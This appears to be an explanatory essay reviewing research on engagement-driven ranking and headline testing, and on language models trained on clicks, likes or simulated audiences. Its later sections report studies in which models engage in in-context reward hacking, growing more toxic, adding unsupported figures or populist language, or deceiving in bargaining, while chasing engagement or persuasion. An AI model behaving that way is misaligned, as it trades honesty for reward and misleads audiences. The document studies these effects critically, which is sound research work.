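### Headline tests at Upworthy

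Upworthy, an American website founded in 2012, grew quickly by testing headlines on its visitors. Editors commonly proposed 25 headlines for a story and put the most promising into an A/B test. Researchers were later given a small part of the test records and had to register their hypotheses before they could see the rest. This made it harder to search through thousands of headlines for a pattern and then present it as something they had predicted.

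In *Negativity drives online news consumption* (2023), Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues started with 22,743 experiments from 2013 to 2015, which covered about 105,000 versions of stories and more than 370 million impressions. Discarding experiments with only one headline and merging duplicates left 12,448 experiments and 53,699 headlines. They used a dictionary to count negative words, such as "wrong" and "awful", and positive ones, such as "love" and "beautiful". They compared headlines for the same story, so a popular subject couldn't distort the result.

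In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each negative word raised the click-through rate by 2.3% and each positive word lowered it by about 1%. These are relative changes. The average rate was 1.39%, so one negative word would raise it to about 1.42%, or from 139 to 142 clicks per 10,000 impressions.

An editor could not see an effect this small in a single test. A test would need about 2.1 million impressions per headline to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and Upworthy's tests averaged about 3,800 per headline. The pattern is visible only when someone pools thousands of tests, as YouTube could do with the tests its creators have run.

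In *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues (2023) formed 24,333 pairs of headlines for the same story from the same archive and asked which features the winning headline tended to have. They estimated that a headline with a negative word had about a 54% chance of beating one without, if the two were otherwise alike. Positive words had no statistically significant effect. Words like "I" and "my" helped slightly more than negative words did, as did "he" and "she", while "we" and "our" hurt.

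Gligorić and colleagues also trained a model on the first part of the archive and used it to predict winners in the rest. It was right 54.4% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Its best result was 58.3%, for pairs with larger differences in clicks. The model used only eleven simple features, so a modern language model might well do better. But whether an Upworthy headline sounded negative explained little of why it won or lost.

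### Which emotions attract clicks

Robertson and colleagues also found that negative words had the strongest effect in stories about government and the economy. Words associated with sadness raised clicks slightly, while words associated with joy or fear lowered them. The researchers had predicted that fear would raise clicks. The result for anger was inconclusive. Headlines with moral language got fewer clicks, although an exploratory analysis linked outrage and disapproval to more clicks.

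These finer results depend on the dictionaries, which count words regardless of context. In one headline, the main dictionary counted the "kind" in "kind of important" as positive. Two other dictionaries produced similar results for negative words in general, but the results for individual emotions are less certain.

The lack of a clear effect for anger is surprising, because other researchers have repeatedly linked anger to sharing. Robertson and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because clicks are private, whereas other people can see what someone shares and learn something about them from it. Someone may share an angry post to show which side they are on, without much wanting to read it. If so, a platform that ranks by shares will favour different material from one that ranks by clicks, even with the same users.

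### When clickbait stops working

Upworthy was famous for clickbait, and two years of its own records suggest that the style became less effective. Later headlines got far fewer clicks than early ones. In Robertson and colleagues' model, publishing one standard deviation later lowered the odds of a click by about 27%, while one standard deviation more negative words raised them by only 1.5%. The researchers suggest that readers responded most when the style was new. Other things may also have changed, including the audience and the competition, so readers tiring of the style may not explain the whole decline.

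Maria Molina, S. Shyam Sundar and colleagues (2021) tested clickbait more directly in *Does Clickbait Actually Attract More Clicks?* In one experiment, headlines with a single clickbait feature, such as a question or a list, made people no more curious than ordinary headlines for the same news story. When the researchers then ran four automatic clickbait detectors on real headlines, the detectors agreed only 47% of the time. "Clickbait" is evidently too loose a category to predict much. "Seven bridges with hidden cracks" and "You won't believe what inspectors found" may both count as clickbait, but there is no reason to expect people to respond to them in the same way.

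An AI that imitates old clickbait won't necessarily gain clicks. But one that keeps testing could drop a formula that stops working and find another, and evidence against any particular style of clickbait does little to rule this out.

### Anger in Twitter's ranked feed

A headline test holds the story constant, but a recommender also chooses between stories. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) examined this choice on Twitter, now X, in February 2023. The researchers had 806 American users install a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown each person. At the same moment, they retrieved the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated the tweets from both feeds in random order.

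The table shows the difference between the ranked and chronological feeds in standard deviations (SD). Psychologists conventionally call a difference of 0.2 SD small and 0.5 SD medium.

| Participants' rating | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in all tweets | +0.47 SD |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 SD |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 SD |
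| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 SD |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 SD |

Twitter's ranking showed people angrier and more hostile tweets than an unranked feed of the accounts they followed would have. Participants felt worse about the other political side after reading the ranked tweets. The tweets also made them feel angrier, sadder and more anxious, but happier too.

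The last two rows matter most for the use of engagement as a proxy for what people want. Twitter's internal experiments had shown that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed. But the study's participants said they wanted the ranked feed's tweets only slightly more than the chronological feed's, and they wanted its political tweets less.

People sometimes seem to react to posts they would rather not have seen. An economist might trust behaviour over surveys, since people may tell a researcher that they dislike political fights because it sounds better, then go home and read them. Milli and colleagues can't fully rule this out, but it seems less likely because participants rated the ranked feed slightly higher overall and lower only for politics.

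The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and the study covered only one point in time. The comparison may also understate the effect of ranking, because people found some of the accounts they follow through the ranked feed, and the owners of the accounts they follow may have learned to write what the ranking promotes.

### Replies as a sign of interest

In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) suggest how a ranking could come to favour posts that people don't want. They asked 715 American users of X about their basic values, such as caring for others or respect for tradition, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts. The posts of accounts that people followed matched their own values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values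 that X's ranking amplified had a correlation of −0.15 with users' own, so on average the ranking promoted posts that fitted people's values less well. The mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04).

People tended to like and repost posts that matched their values. Their replies matched their values much less closely, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative, probably because people often reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of the engagement that Epstein and colleagues recorded, but code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. At that ratio, a 1% chance of a reply would add as much to a post's score as a 27% chance of a like.

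A viewer who writes "this is nonsense" under the video of two guests arguing about the Mill Street beam could thus see more such videos in their feed. Epstein and colleagues haven't shown that this happens on X. Their data on likes, reposts and replies came from only 149 people over 24 hours, and they say the mechanism still needs to be tested in an experiment.

### Outrage and falsehood

None of these results concerns accuracy. In *Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online*, McLoughlin, Brady and colleagues (2024) studied outrage and misinformation together. They defined outrage as a mixture of anger and disgust at something people consider morally wrong. They collected more than a million Facebook links and 44,529 tweets, and classed each link as misinformation or trustworthy news using professional ratings of its source website.

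Links from misinformation sites provoked more outrage on both platforms. On Twitter, the odds that a response contained outrage were on average 1.86 times as high as for trustworthy sites. Part of that gap could arise because the two kinds of site have different readers. When McLoughlin and colleagues compared links posted by the same users, the odds were still 1.57 times as high. Unreliable sites also publish some accurate articles, so classifying links by site measures falsehood only approximately.

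They then ran experiments with individual headlines that fact-checkers had judged true or false. In the first, 730 people said how likely they were to share each headline. Participants were more willing to share headlines that provoked outrage, and about equally willing to share true and false ones. Outrage increased this willingness by about the same amount for true and false headlines.

In this experiment, people's willingness to share depended on tone, not truth. A ranking based on shares could still promote falsehood indirectly if false material provokes more outrage. Suppose a platform has 1,000 true headlines and 1,000 false ones, and that 20% of the true ones and 32% of the false ones provoke outrage, roughly the gap in the Twitter data. If people share each outrageous headline twice and each of the others once, the true headlines get 1,200 shares and the false ones get 1,320, or 10%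 more, even though nobody preferred them for being false. A platform that promoted outrage would also spread accurate reports of real scandals, since those provoke outrage too.

In the second experiment, 745 other people rated the accuracy of the headlines. They could tell true from false to some extent, and McLoughlin and colleagues detected no effect of outrage on this ability. But the margin of error was wide enough to include an effect as large as the whole difference in ratings between true and false headlines, so the experiment can't rule out that outrage harms judgement.

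Facebook links that drew more outrage, measured by "angry" reactions, also got more shares from people who hadn't opened them. This association was slightly stronger for misinformation sites, but the difference was tiny by 2020, and other emotional reactions had similar effects. A recommender that treats shares as evidence of interest in an article will therefore count many shares from people who never read it.

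Emotional language is common in health misinformation too. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, cites a review in which 14 of 15 studies found more emotional rhetoric in misinformation than in factual information.

### Switching Facebook and Instagram to chronological feeds

Even if ranked feeds contain more anger and hostility, replacing them may not make people less polarised. For *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta during the 2020 US election campaign to move some consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds, while others kept the usual ranking. After up to three months, the researchers found no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes.

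The chronological feed substantially reduced the time people spent on both platforms. On Facebook, it showed them less uncivil content and fewer slurs, but on both platforms it showed them more political content and more material from untrustworthy sources.

The last result is evidence against the idea that ranking by engagement always spreads misinformation, but it isn't conclusive, because Facebook's usual ranking wasn't based on engagement alone. Gligorić and colleagues recount, for example, that the company had announced changes to curb clickbait in 2016. Guess and colleagues compared a chronological feed with Facebook's usual ranking, which included safeguards. A ranking based only on engagement might have spread more misinformation than either.

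Other experiments in the same project showed people less content from politically like-minded sources, or removed reshared posts from their feeds. Neither change affected political attitudes, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown*, an interview with Guess. Garcia (2023), in *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*, concluded that the project showed the limits of trying to reduce polarisation by altering feeds.

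### Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a website that resembled YouTube, filled it with real YouTube videos about gun control or the minimum wage, and ran four experiments with 8,883 people in total. In the first three, each person saw an opening video and then chose what to watch next from four recommendations, up to a total of five videos. For some people, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video they had just seen. For others, the four were split evenly between the two sides.

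The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but had little effect on their opinions. Compared with balanced recommendations, the share of liberal videos people chose was 6 percentage points higher among liberals and 12 points lower among conservatives. In one experiment, the slanted list shifted conservatives' views to the right by 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the views of moderates who started with a conservative video by 0.05. Almost all the other effects on attitudes were too small to distinguish from zero.

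The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole" theory that recommenders lead people to ever more extreme videos. Liu and colleagues showed some people increasingly extreme videos and others videos of constant extremity, and again found no substantial effect on attitudes. In the real recommendations they had collected from YouTube, extreme videos tended to lead to slightly more moderate ones.

People watched for 23 minutes on average, which is long for a persuasion experiment but short compared with years of using YouTube. Liu and colleagues stress that they can't rule out long-term effects, effects on a small vulnerable group, or harm from earlier versions of YouTube's recommender. Both topics were familiar political disputes, and people may be easier to persuade of a false claim about something unfamiliar, such as a bridge they have never heard of.

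### Turning X's algorithm on and off

In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used this option to run an experiment without the company's help. They paid American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. About a quarter had used the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could measure the effect of turning the algorithm on as well as off.

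| Result after seven weeks | Stayed chronological | Switched to ranked | Stayed ranked | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| Considered criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's president | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed conservative accounts | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

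Turning the algorithm on moved opinions on current issues in a conservative direction, mostly among Republicans and independents. Turning it off didn't move them back. Neither change affected which party people supported or how they felt about the two parties.

The likely reason, shown in the last row, is that the ranked feed introduced people to conservative activists and some people followed them. Those who later switched to a chronological feed kept seeing posts from these accounts. The Meta experiment only turned algorithms off, so it could have missed an effect that had already happened.

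This explanation fits the figures well, but it isn't certain. People who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure. There were also only about 1,200 of them, so the sizes of the effects are uncertain. For instance, the increase in the share of people who considered the Trump investigations unacceptable could plausibly be from 1 to 10 percentage points.

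The experiment also doesn't establish that engagement favours conservative views. The ranked feed did select more popular posts, averaging 13,212 likes compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. It also cut news organisations' share of posts from 27% to 11% and raised political activists' share from 22% to 27%. But Gauthier and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of predicted engagement from the effects of other choices by X's engineers or its owner, Elon Musk. An earlier study had found that Twitter's ranking already favoured right-wing content before Musk bought the company, so his preferences are at most part of the explanation.

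### How feeds can change while attitudes don't

One reason a large change to a feed may have little effect on people's views is that it can make only a small change to what they watch. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, people chose up to four videos after the first, so a shift of 12 percentage points in those choices amounts to about half a video. The videos could persuade, since moderates' views depended on whether their first video was liberal or conservative. But replacing half a video was probably too little to affect people's views.

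Changes can also cancel out. Suppose someone reads 100 posts a day on a ranked feed, and 10 of them are political. On a chronological feed, 12% of posts are political, but the person gets bored and reads only 80, so they still see about 10 political posts a day. In the Meta experiment, the chronological feed similarly reduced time on the platforms and raised the share of political content. It also reduced uncivil posts on Facebook but increased untrustworthy ones, which could have pushed attitudes in different directions.

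Results also depend on which attitudes are measured. Party loyalty and dislike of the other party build up over many years, so a few weeks of different posts will rarely change them. Opinions about a new war or a current court case are less settled, and those are the ones that changed on X. Even dislike of the other party may respond to a more targeted change. Gauthier and colleagues cite another experiment on X in which moving hostile and anti-democratic posts up or down the feed affected how people felt about their opponents.

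Finally, each of these experiments changed the feeds of only a few thousand people. Politicians, journalists and creators kept writing for the ranked feeds that most of their audience still used. People with a chronological feed therefore still read posts whose authors were competing for engagement, and comparing users of the same platform cannot measure the effect of that competition.

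## Language models that learn from audience response

Language models now write headlines and posts too, and a model can learn from the audience in three ways. Suppose an editing agent writes five titles for the Mill Street video. Software can try all five on viewers and keep the one that does best. When the agent needs titles for the next video, it can put the results into the model's prompt, the text the model reads before answering. Or engineers can train the model on thousands of such results, which changes its weights, the numbers that determine what it writes.

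Selecting among a model's titles does not change the model, so it will write the next five in the same style. Past results included in a prompt affect only the answers that follow it. Training affects everything the model writes afterwards, including titles for channels whose viewers had no part in it, and nobody can read the weights, as a creator can read a prompt, to find out what the model learned.

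### Selecting headlines with LOLA

An ordinary bandit algorithm starts with no information about which headline is better, so it uses many impressions on weak ones. In *LOLA*, Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng (2024) started a bandit with a language model's predictions of each headline's click-through rate. They trained Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights, on 70% of 17,681 headline tests from the Upworthy archive. They used another 10% to tune the bandit and the remaining 20% to evaluate it.

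On its own, the trained model identified the most-clicked headline in 46.9% of tests, compared with 33.0% for random guessing. That is far from reliable, but people did no better than chance when shown pairs of headlines with clearly different click-through rates.

LOLA treats the model's prediction as if it were a small amount of past traffic. A predicted CTR of 2% counts as 20 clicks from 1,000 imaginary impressions. For each headline, LOLA then calculates two optimistic estimates of the CTR, one from real clicks alone and one that includes the imaginary traffic. If a headline has c clicks from n impressions, the model predicted a CTR of m, and the test has used t impressions in total, the estimates are

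U₁ = c/n + 0.08 √(log t / n)

U₂ = (c + 1,000m)/(n + 1,000) + 0.08 √(log t / (n + 1,000)).

The square-root terms are margins for uncertainty, which shrink as data on a headline accumulates. LOLA takes the lower of the two estimates for each headline and shows the headline with the highest result.

Suppose the model predicts a CTR of 2% for title A and 1% for title B, when the true rates are the reverse. After 100 impressions each, with one click for A and two for B, the scores are 2.5% and 1.6%, so LOLA keeps showing A, the weaker title. If both reach 2,000 impressions at their true rates, the scores are 1.5% and 2.1%, and LOLA shows B. By then A's score is based only on its real clicks. Taking the lower estimate limits how long LOLA keeps showing an overrated title.

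The table shows how many more clicks LOLA earned than three alternatives.

| Average impressions per headline | Compared with the model's prediction alone | Compared with a bandit without predictions | Compared with an A/B test, then showing the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | +0.1% | +7.0% | +8.7% |
| 400 | +3.0% | +4.0% | +5.8% |
| 1,000 | +5.0% | +2.2% | +5.1% |

The predictions help most when traffic is scarce, as it is for a small channel whose title tests rarely find a winner. But Ye and colleagues tested LOLA on clicks simulated from the archived CTRs, not on a live site, and Upworthy's editors wrote all the headlines. The researchers suggest that AI-written headlines could compete in the same way, and that the reward could be reading time instead of clicks. Either way, LOLA doesn't use any information about whether a headline is true.

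### Putting past results in the prompt

Ye and colleagues also showed past test results to OpenAI's GPT-4, which they didn't train. When asked to pick the catchiest headline, it was right 37.9% of the time without examples, 40.0% after seeing two earlier tests with the winners marked, and 39.2% after seeing five. Accuracy barely changed when they marked losing headlines as the winners instead (38.8% with two examples and 38.3% with five). GPT-4 evidently learned almost nothing about the audience from the winner labels. But a handful of examples is very little to learn from, and current models are much stronger and can read far more results at once.

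In *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (2024), Alexander Pan, Erik Jones and colleagues had language models write Twitter posts and then rewrite them over several rounds to make them more engaging, with earlier attempts in the prompt. Engagement rose with each round, and so did toxicity, although nobody had asked for toxic posts and the models' weights never changed. Pan and colleagues call this in-context reward hacking, in which a model uses feedback in its prompt to pursue a goal and causes harmful side effects.

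The experiment simulated engagement, so it doesn't show that real users would have preferred the more toxic posts. Toxicity is also different from falsehood. The finding matters mainly for testing these systems, because someone who checks only a model's first draft will miss a problem that develops over repeated rewrites. A creator who asks YouTube's Ask Studio for one set of ideas based on the channel's analytics goes through a single round, but an agent that rewrote the Mill Street title every morning using the previous day's figures would go through dozens of rounds.

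### Training on clicks with Meta's AdLlama

Researchers were training text generators on audience response before today's chatbots existed. In *Clickbait?* (2019), Xu, Wu and colleagues set out to generate sensational headlines. They trained a scorer to distinguish between online headlines with many comments and plain machine-written summaries, then used its score as the reward for a headline generator. People judged 60.8% of the resulting headlines to be sensational. Maximising the score alone produced unnatural phrases, so the researchers balanced it against imitation of ordinary headlines. By 2023, when the survey *Natural Language Generation for Advertising* appeared, many research teams had trained ad-writing systems on measures such as click-through rate.

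*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence from a live platform. The researchers trained a model called AdLlama to write suggestions for a Meta tool that offers advertisers variations on their text. Advertisers can use, edit or ignore the suggestions and run up to five versions, and Meta's delivery system favours those that perform best.

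They began with a reward model, which scores a piece of text by how well it is likely to perform. Its training data were about 7 million pairs of ads written by people before the AI tool existed or without its help. The two ads in a pair had the same image and target audience and differed only in their main text, and each had at least 2,000 impressions. If the reward model gives two ads scores of r₁ and r₂, it puts the probability that the first has the higher CTR at

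1/(1 + e^(r₂ − r₁)).

Two ads with equal scores each have a predicted 50% chance of being the better one, and a one-point lead raises that chance to 73%. On pairs outside its training data, the reward model picked the better ad 57% of the time. This is slightly better than guessing and similar to the 54.4% that Gligorić and colleagues' simpler model achieved on Upworthy headlines.

AdLlama started as a version of Llama 2, an older Meta model, with 7 billion weights. In reinforcement learning, it wrote ads, received scores from the reward model and changed its weights to increase

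reward − β × drift − α × length,

where drift measures how far its writing has moved from that of the starting model, and β and α set the size of the penalties. The length penalty was necessary because the model otherwise wrote ads that were too long. After enough training, the scores kept rising while the text became repetitive or irrelevant, which is Goodhart's law again. The team dealt with this by choosing an earlier version of the model, using a second reward model and a small number of human ratings.

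The live test ran for ten weeks from February 2024, with 34,849 American advertisers and about 640,000 ad variations. Half the advertisers got AdLlama, and the others got a model that Meta had trained only to imitate selected ads. AdLlama raised the click-through rate by 6.7%, from roughly 3.1% to 3.3%, though the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to 13%. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations, which gave the delivery system more versions to choose from. Some of the extra clicks may therefore have come from this selection rather than from better writing.

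Jiang and colleagues measured clicks, impressions and the numbers of ads and variations, but not accuracy. They discuss possible trade-offs with creativity and with following an advertiser's instructions, but not with truth. If a bookshop writes "Come visit us today" and the tool suggests "Half-price books this weekend", the reward model might well score the second higher, though it has no information about whether there is a sale. The bookshop can reject the suggestion, so advertisers may have caught many such errors, but nobody has reported how many they missed.

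AdLlama learned from a single batch of old data, whereas the system described in *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (2025) learns from clicks on ads as they run. The paper defines success as a higher CTR than the human-written text. Likes can be a training signal too. In *Characterizing AI Manipulation Risks in Brazilian YouTube Climate Discourse* (2025), a model trained on the most-liked YouTube comments scored 7.25 for estimated engagement, compared with 2.20 for one trained on random comments. But the researchers based the estimate on similarity to popular comments and posted none of the output for viewers to like. A model trained to imitate popular comments will resemble them, so the test probably overstates how much engagement it would get.

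### The design of Moloch's Bargain

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, looked for the harms that the advertising research left out. The title comes from a 2014 essay by Scott Alexander about competition that leaves everyone worse off. They trained two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated audiences with sales pitches for products, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news articles.

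For the social media task, the researchers used 1,024 articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail* for training and another 1,024 for evaluation. They prompted the model to write a post that would get the most likes "while staying faithful to the facts". For each training article, the model wrote two responses, each with some reasoning and a post. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, then played 20 people. In each role, it read both posts, wrote down its thoughts and chose which one to like.

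El and Zou compared two training methods. Rejection fine-tuning keeps the response whose post most personas preferred and discards the other. Training then reduces a loss, a number that is lower when the model does better:

L_RFT = −E[log π(m | a)].

Here a is the article, m is the preferred response, π(m | a) is the probability that the model would write that response, and E is the average over all articles. Doubling the probability of a preferred response lowers its loss by log 2, or about 0.69.

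The other method, text feedback, also trains the model to predict what each persona thought of the two posts. If tᵢ is the comment from persona i, and m₁ and m₂ are the two responses, the loss becomes

L_TFB = L_RFT − λ E[Σᵢ log π(tᵢ | a, m₁, m₂)].

The sum covers all 20 personas, and El and Zou set λ, the weight on these predictions, to 1. The model can learn only which post won from a vote, but it might learn from a comment that the opening was dull or that a statistic was striking.

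Neither loss penalises false statements, so the instruction to stay faithful to the facts was the only protection against them. Each training run took one or two hours on a single graphics processor, which a small marketing firm could afford.

After training, El and Zou had each model compete against its untrained version before the simulated audience. They report an "excess win rate", the number of percentage points by which a model's share of wins exceeds 50%. They used GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, to check the posts for harmful content with fixed questions they call probes.

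### What happened to the posts

| Model | Excess win rate | Posts flagged for disinformation | Posts flagged for encouraging unsafe acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | – | 1.66% | 1.60% |
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | +5.44 | 3.97% | 1.69% |
| Qwen, text feedback | +7.51 | 4.79% | 1.86% |
| Llama, untrained | – | 7.78% | 0.98% |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | +2.82 | 6.64% | 1.24% |
| Llama, text feedback | +2.43 | 5.53% | 1.37% |

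With text feedback, Qwen won 57.5% of its contests, and its rate of disinformation rose by 188.6%, from about 17 to 49 flagged posts out of 1,024. One article reported that a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, had killed at least 78 people, and the trained model's post put the number at 80.

Llama also became more popular with the simulated audience, but its disinformation fell by 14.7% with rejection fine-tuning and by 28.9% with text feedback. El and Zou's abstract on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference, includes Qwen's 188.6% increase but doesn't mention Llama's decline.

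The sales and election tasks had three more probes. One tested for misrepresentation in sales pitches, such as a claim that a watch case was silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. The other two tested for populist language and invented figures in campaign statements. Across the two models and five probes, harmful behaviour rose with both training methods in nine of the ten combinations, the exception being Llama's social media disinformation.

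Some of the nine increases are tiny. Qwen's posts encouraging unsafe acts rose from about 16 to 19 at most, which could easily be chance. The rise in Qwen's disinformation is too large to be explained by chance. Qwen's use of populist language rose from 26.7% to about 30% of campaign statements.

### How well the experiment supports its conclusion

El and Zou conclude that competing for an audience makes a model less honest and less safe. However, they measured engagement by having one AI choose between two posts, with no human readers. The AI played 20 personas, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and the embittered Shakespearean actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. Real users can ignore both posts, and some will know enough to catch an invented fact. El and Zou acknowledge that this could reduce the harm.

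El and Zou ran one check with people, using sales pitches from a Llama model trained with text feedback. Participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), close to the simulated 55.9%. This is good evidence that the simulation predicted human taste in product descriptions, but it is less conclusive than the reported significance suggests. El and Zou counted every choice as independent, although all 925 came from just 38 people, who each judged up to 25 of the 49 pairs of pitches. The check didn't cover social media or elections, or test whether people preferred the pitches that contained false claims.

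The probe for disinformation only checked whether a post contained numbers or other quantitative claims that weren't in the source. If Qwen had written about the Mill Street closure, the probe would have flagged "the 60-year-old bridge" when the article didn't give an age, even if the figure was right. It would have missed "They KNEW it would collapse", which contains no number. The results therefore cover only unsupported figures, which are one kind of misleading content.

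El and Zou checked the AI judge against human labels on 20 examples per probe. Its labels matched the human ones on 18 of 20 examples for four of the probes, including both disinformation probes, and on 16 of 20 for unsafe encouragement, where it missed four harmful cases. This is reassuring about gross errors, but when the judge flags fewer than 5% of posts, a small change in its mistakes could noticeably affect the measured rate. Twenty examples per probe can't show whether it made the same mistakes before and after training.

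The researchers repeated the whole experiment with a different simulated audience, described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models again won more contests, but the harms were less consistent. By the same count, harmful behaviour rose with both training methods in only five of the ten pairs, fell with both in two, and went in different directions in three. Qwen's social media disinformation fell by 11.9% with rejection fine-tuning but rose by 77.4% with text feedback. Llama's fell with both methods, although its excess win rates, 5.10 and 5.83 points, were about twice as high as with the original audience.

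This second experiment also shows roughly how much the figures vary by chance. The untrained Qwen model had learned from neither audience, yet GPT-4o flagged 2.70% of its posts, compared with 1.66% in the first experiment. Measured from 2.70%, the headline increase of 188.6% would have been 77%.

Populist language and sales misrepresentation rose for both models with both audiences. The populism result is stronger, because misrepresentation was rare and for Qwen sometimes rose by only about one pitch in a thousand. El and Zou suggest that populist language appeals to many kinds of people, while the appeal of invented figures may depend more on the audience. If so, the experiment is better evidence that competing for an audience makes models more sensational than that it makes them less truthful.

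Even where harms rose, competition may not have been the only cause. With rejection fine-tuning, Qwen's sales misrepresentation rose by 57% while its excess win rate was just 0.08 points, so the model became less accurate with almost no gain in persuasiveness. Training a model on any social media text might have some of the same effects. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) trained models on posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found that they did worse on a test of truthfulness. Training on Reddit posts lowered truthfulness by a similar amount, and neither kind of training involved competing for an audience. The comparison is imperfect because El and Zou's models learned from their own posts. El and Zou compared their trained models only with untrained ones and with each other. Including a model trained on posts chosen at random from each pair would have shown how much of the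 change was due to the audience's preferences.

### Accuracy when the audience is real

The closest test with real people concerns persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with language models set up to change their minds. The researchers trained a reward model on more than 56,000 of these conversations to predict how much a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the AI then generated at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. Like LOLA, this method selects from several candidates, but it uses a prediction instead of a live test.

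Choosing replies in this way made two Llama models more persuasive by 2.32 points on a 100-point scale and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. As in El and Zou's experiment, an AI fact-checker rated the claims, but this one was much better validated, as its ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained the same models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. This resembles rejection fine-tuning, since the model copies what worked. The share of accurate claims rose by 4.89 percentage points, and persuasion didn't change significantly. Accuracy may have risen because many of the conversations came from larger, more accurate models. Even so, the result shows that imitating successful text doesn't always make a model less truthful.

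The falsehoods may have been a side effect of making more claims. Selecting replies for persuasion added about one checkable claim per conversation, and across the experiments, AIs that made more claims were more persuasive and often less accurate. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. This suggests that an AI could stop making false claims without losing much influence. *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (2026) applies a similar idea to headlines by limiting how far a rewrite may depart from the original meaning.

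However, persuasion is different from engagement. These participants were paid to take part and talked with the AI for nine minutes on average. Readers decide whether to click on a title in a second or two, and a title has room for perhaps one claim, so it can't attract clicks by adding more claims.

### Later work and the missing live test

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have repeated El and Zou's experiment with real social media users or with one of the strongest current models. El and Zou did train GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service. It gained up to 8 points in sales but at most about 3 on social media, and text feedback made it slightly less popular with one audience. They published no harm ratings for it. OpenAI's safety checks rejected the election training job but allowed the other two.

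Related studies have mixed results. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports strategic deception among AI agents bargaining in simulated sales, and warns that the same could happen in real markets when companies train agents to maximise profit. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested several kinds of training. Rewarding honest outcomes made a model lie less often. Training it on successful deception made some of its lies more convincing, but did not clearly change how often it lied. Fifty steps of reinforcement learning moved the deception rate only 2 points towards whichever goal was rewarded, too little to distinguish from chance. What a model learns from competition evidently depends on the reward and the training method, and 50 steps may be too few to reveal a slow change.

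Meta's experiment came closest to a test that would settle whether training a model on clicks leads to more false claims in ads. It had real users, a model trained on their clicks and a randomly chosen comparison group, but nobody checked whether the ads were true. Fact-checkers could compare a random sample of ads from each group with the advertisers' own product pages. If 2% of ads in the comparison group made a false claim, checking about 3,800 ads from each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 3% in the other group. Meta's advertisers created 640,000 ad variations during the test, far more than this sample would require.

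## Feedback loops between audience and content

When a sensational title does well, it can affect later videos in three ways. The recommender trains on the clicks the title drew, creators and editing agents copy it, and the people who watched may come to want, or at least expect, more of the same. Each is a feedback loop, in which the result of one round helps determine the next. The loops run at very different speeds, and different things slow them down.

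### Recommenders that learn from their own choices

The first loop runs through the log of behaviour that the recommender trains on, and each round can take minutes. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, built for a recommendation product. Some machines train continuously on clicks and likes as they arrive. Every few minutes, they send updated model parameters to the machines that choose what people see. They mostly send the parameters for users and items with recent activity, because a whole model can take up several terabytes. ByteDance's engineers wanted frequent updates because a person's interests can change from one minute to the next.

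The log only covers what the recommender showed, so the recommender corrects some mistakes better than others. If it wrongly predicts that commuters will like the Mill Street bridge video, it shows them the video and lowers its prediction when they ignore it. But if it wrongly predicts that they won't like the video, it doesn't show it to them, so it never collects the clicks that would correct the prediction. Adding some random recommendations reduces this effect, as do clicks from people who find the video through a search or a friend.

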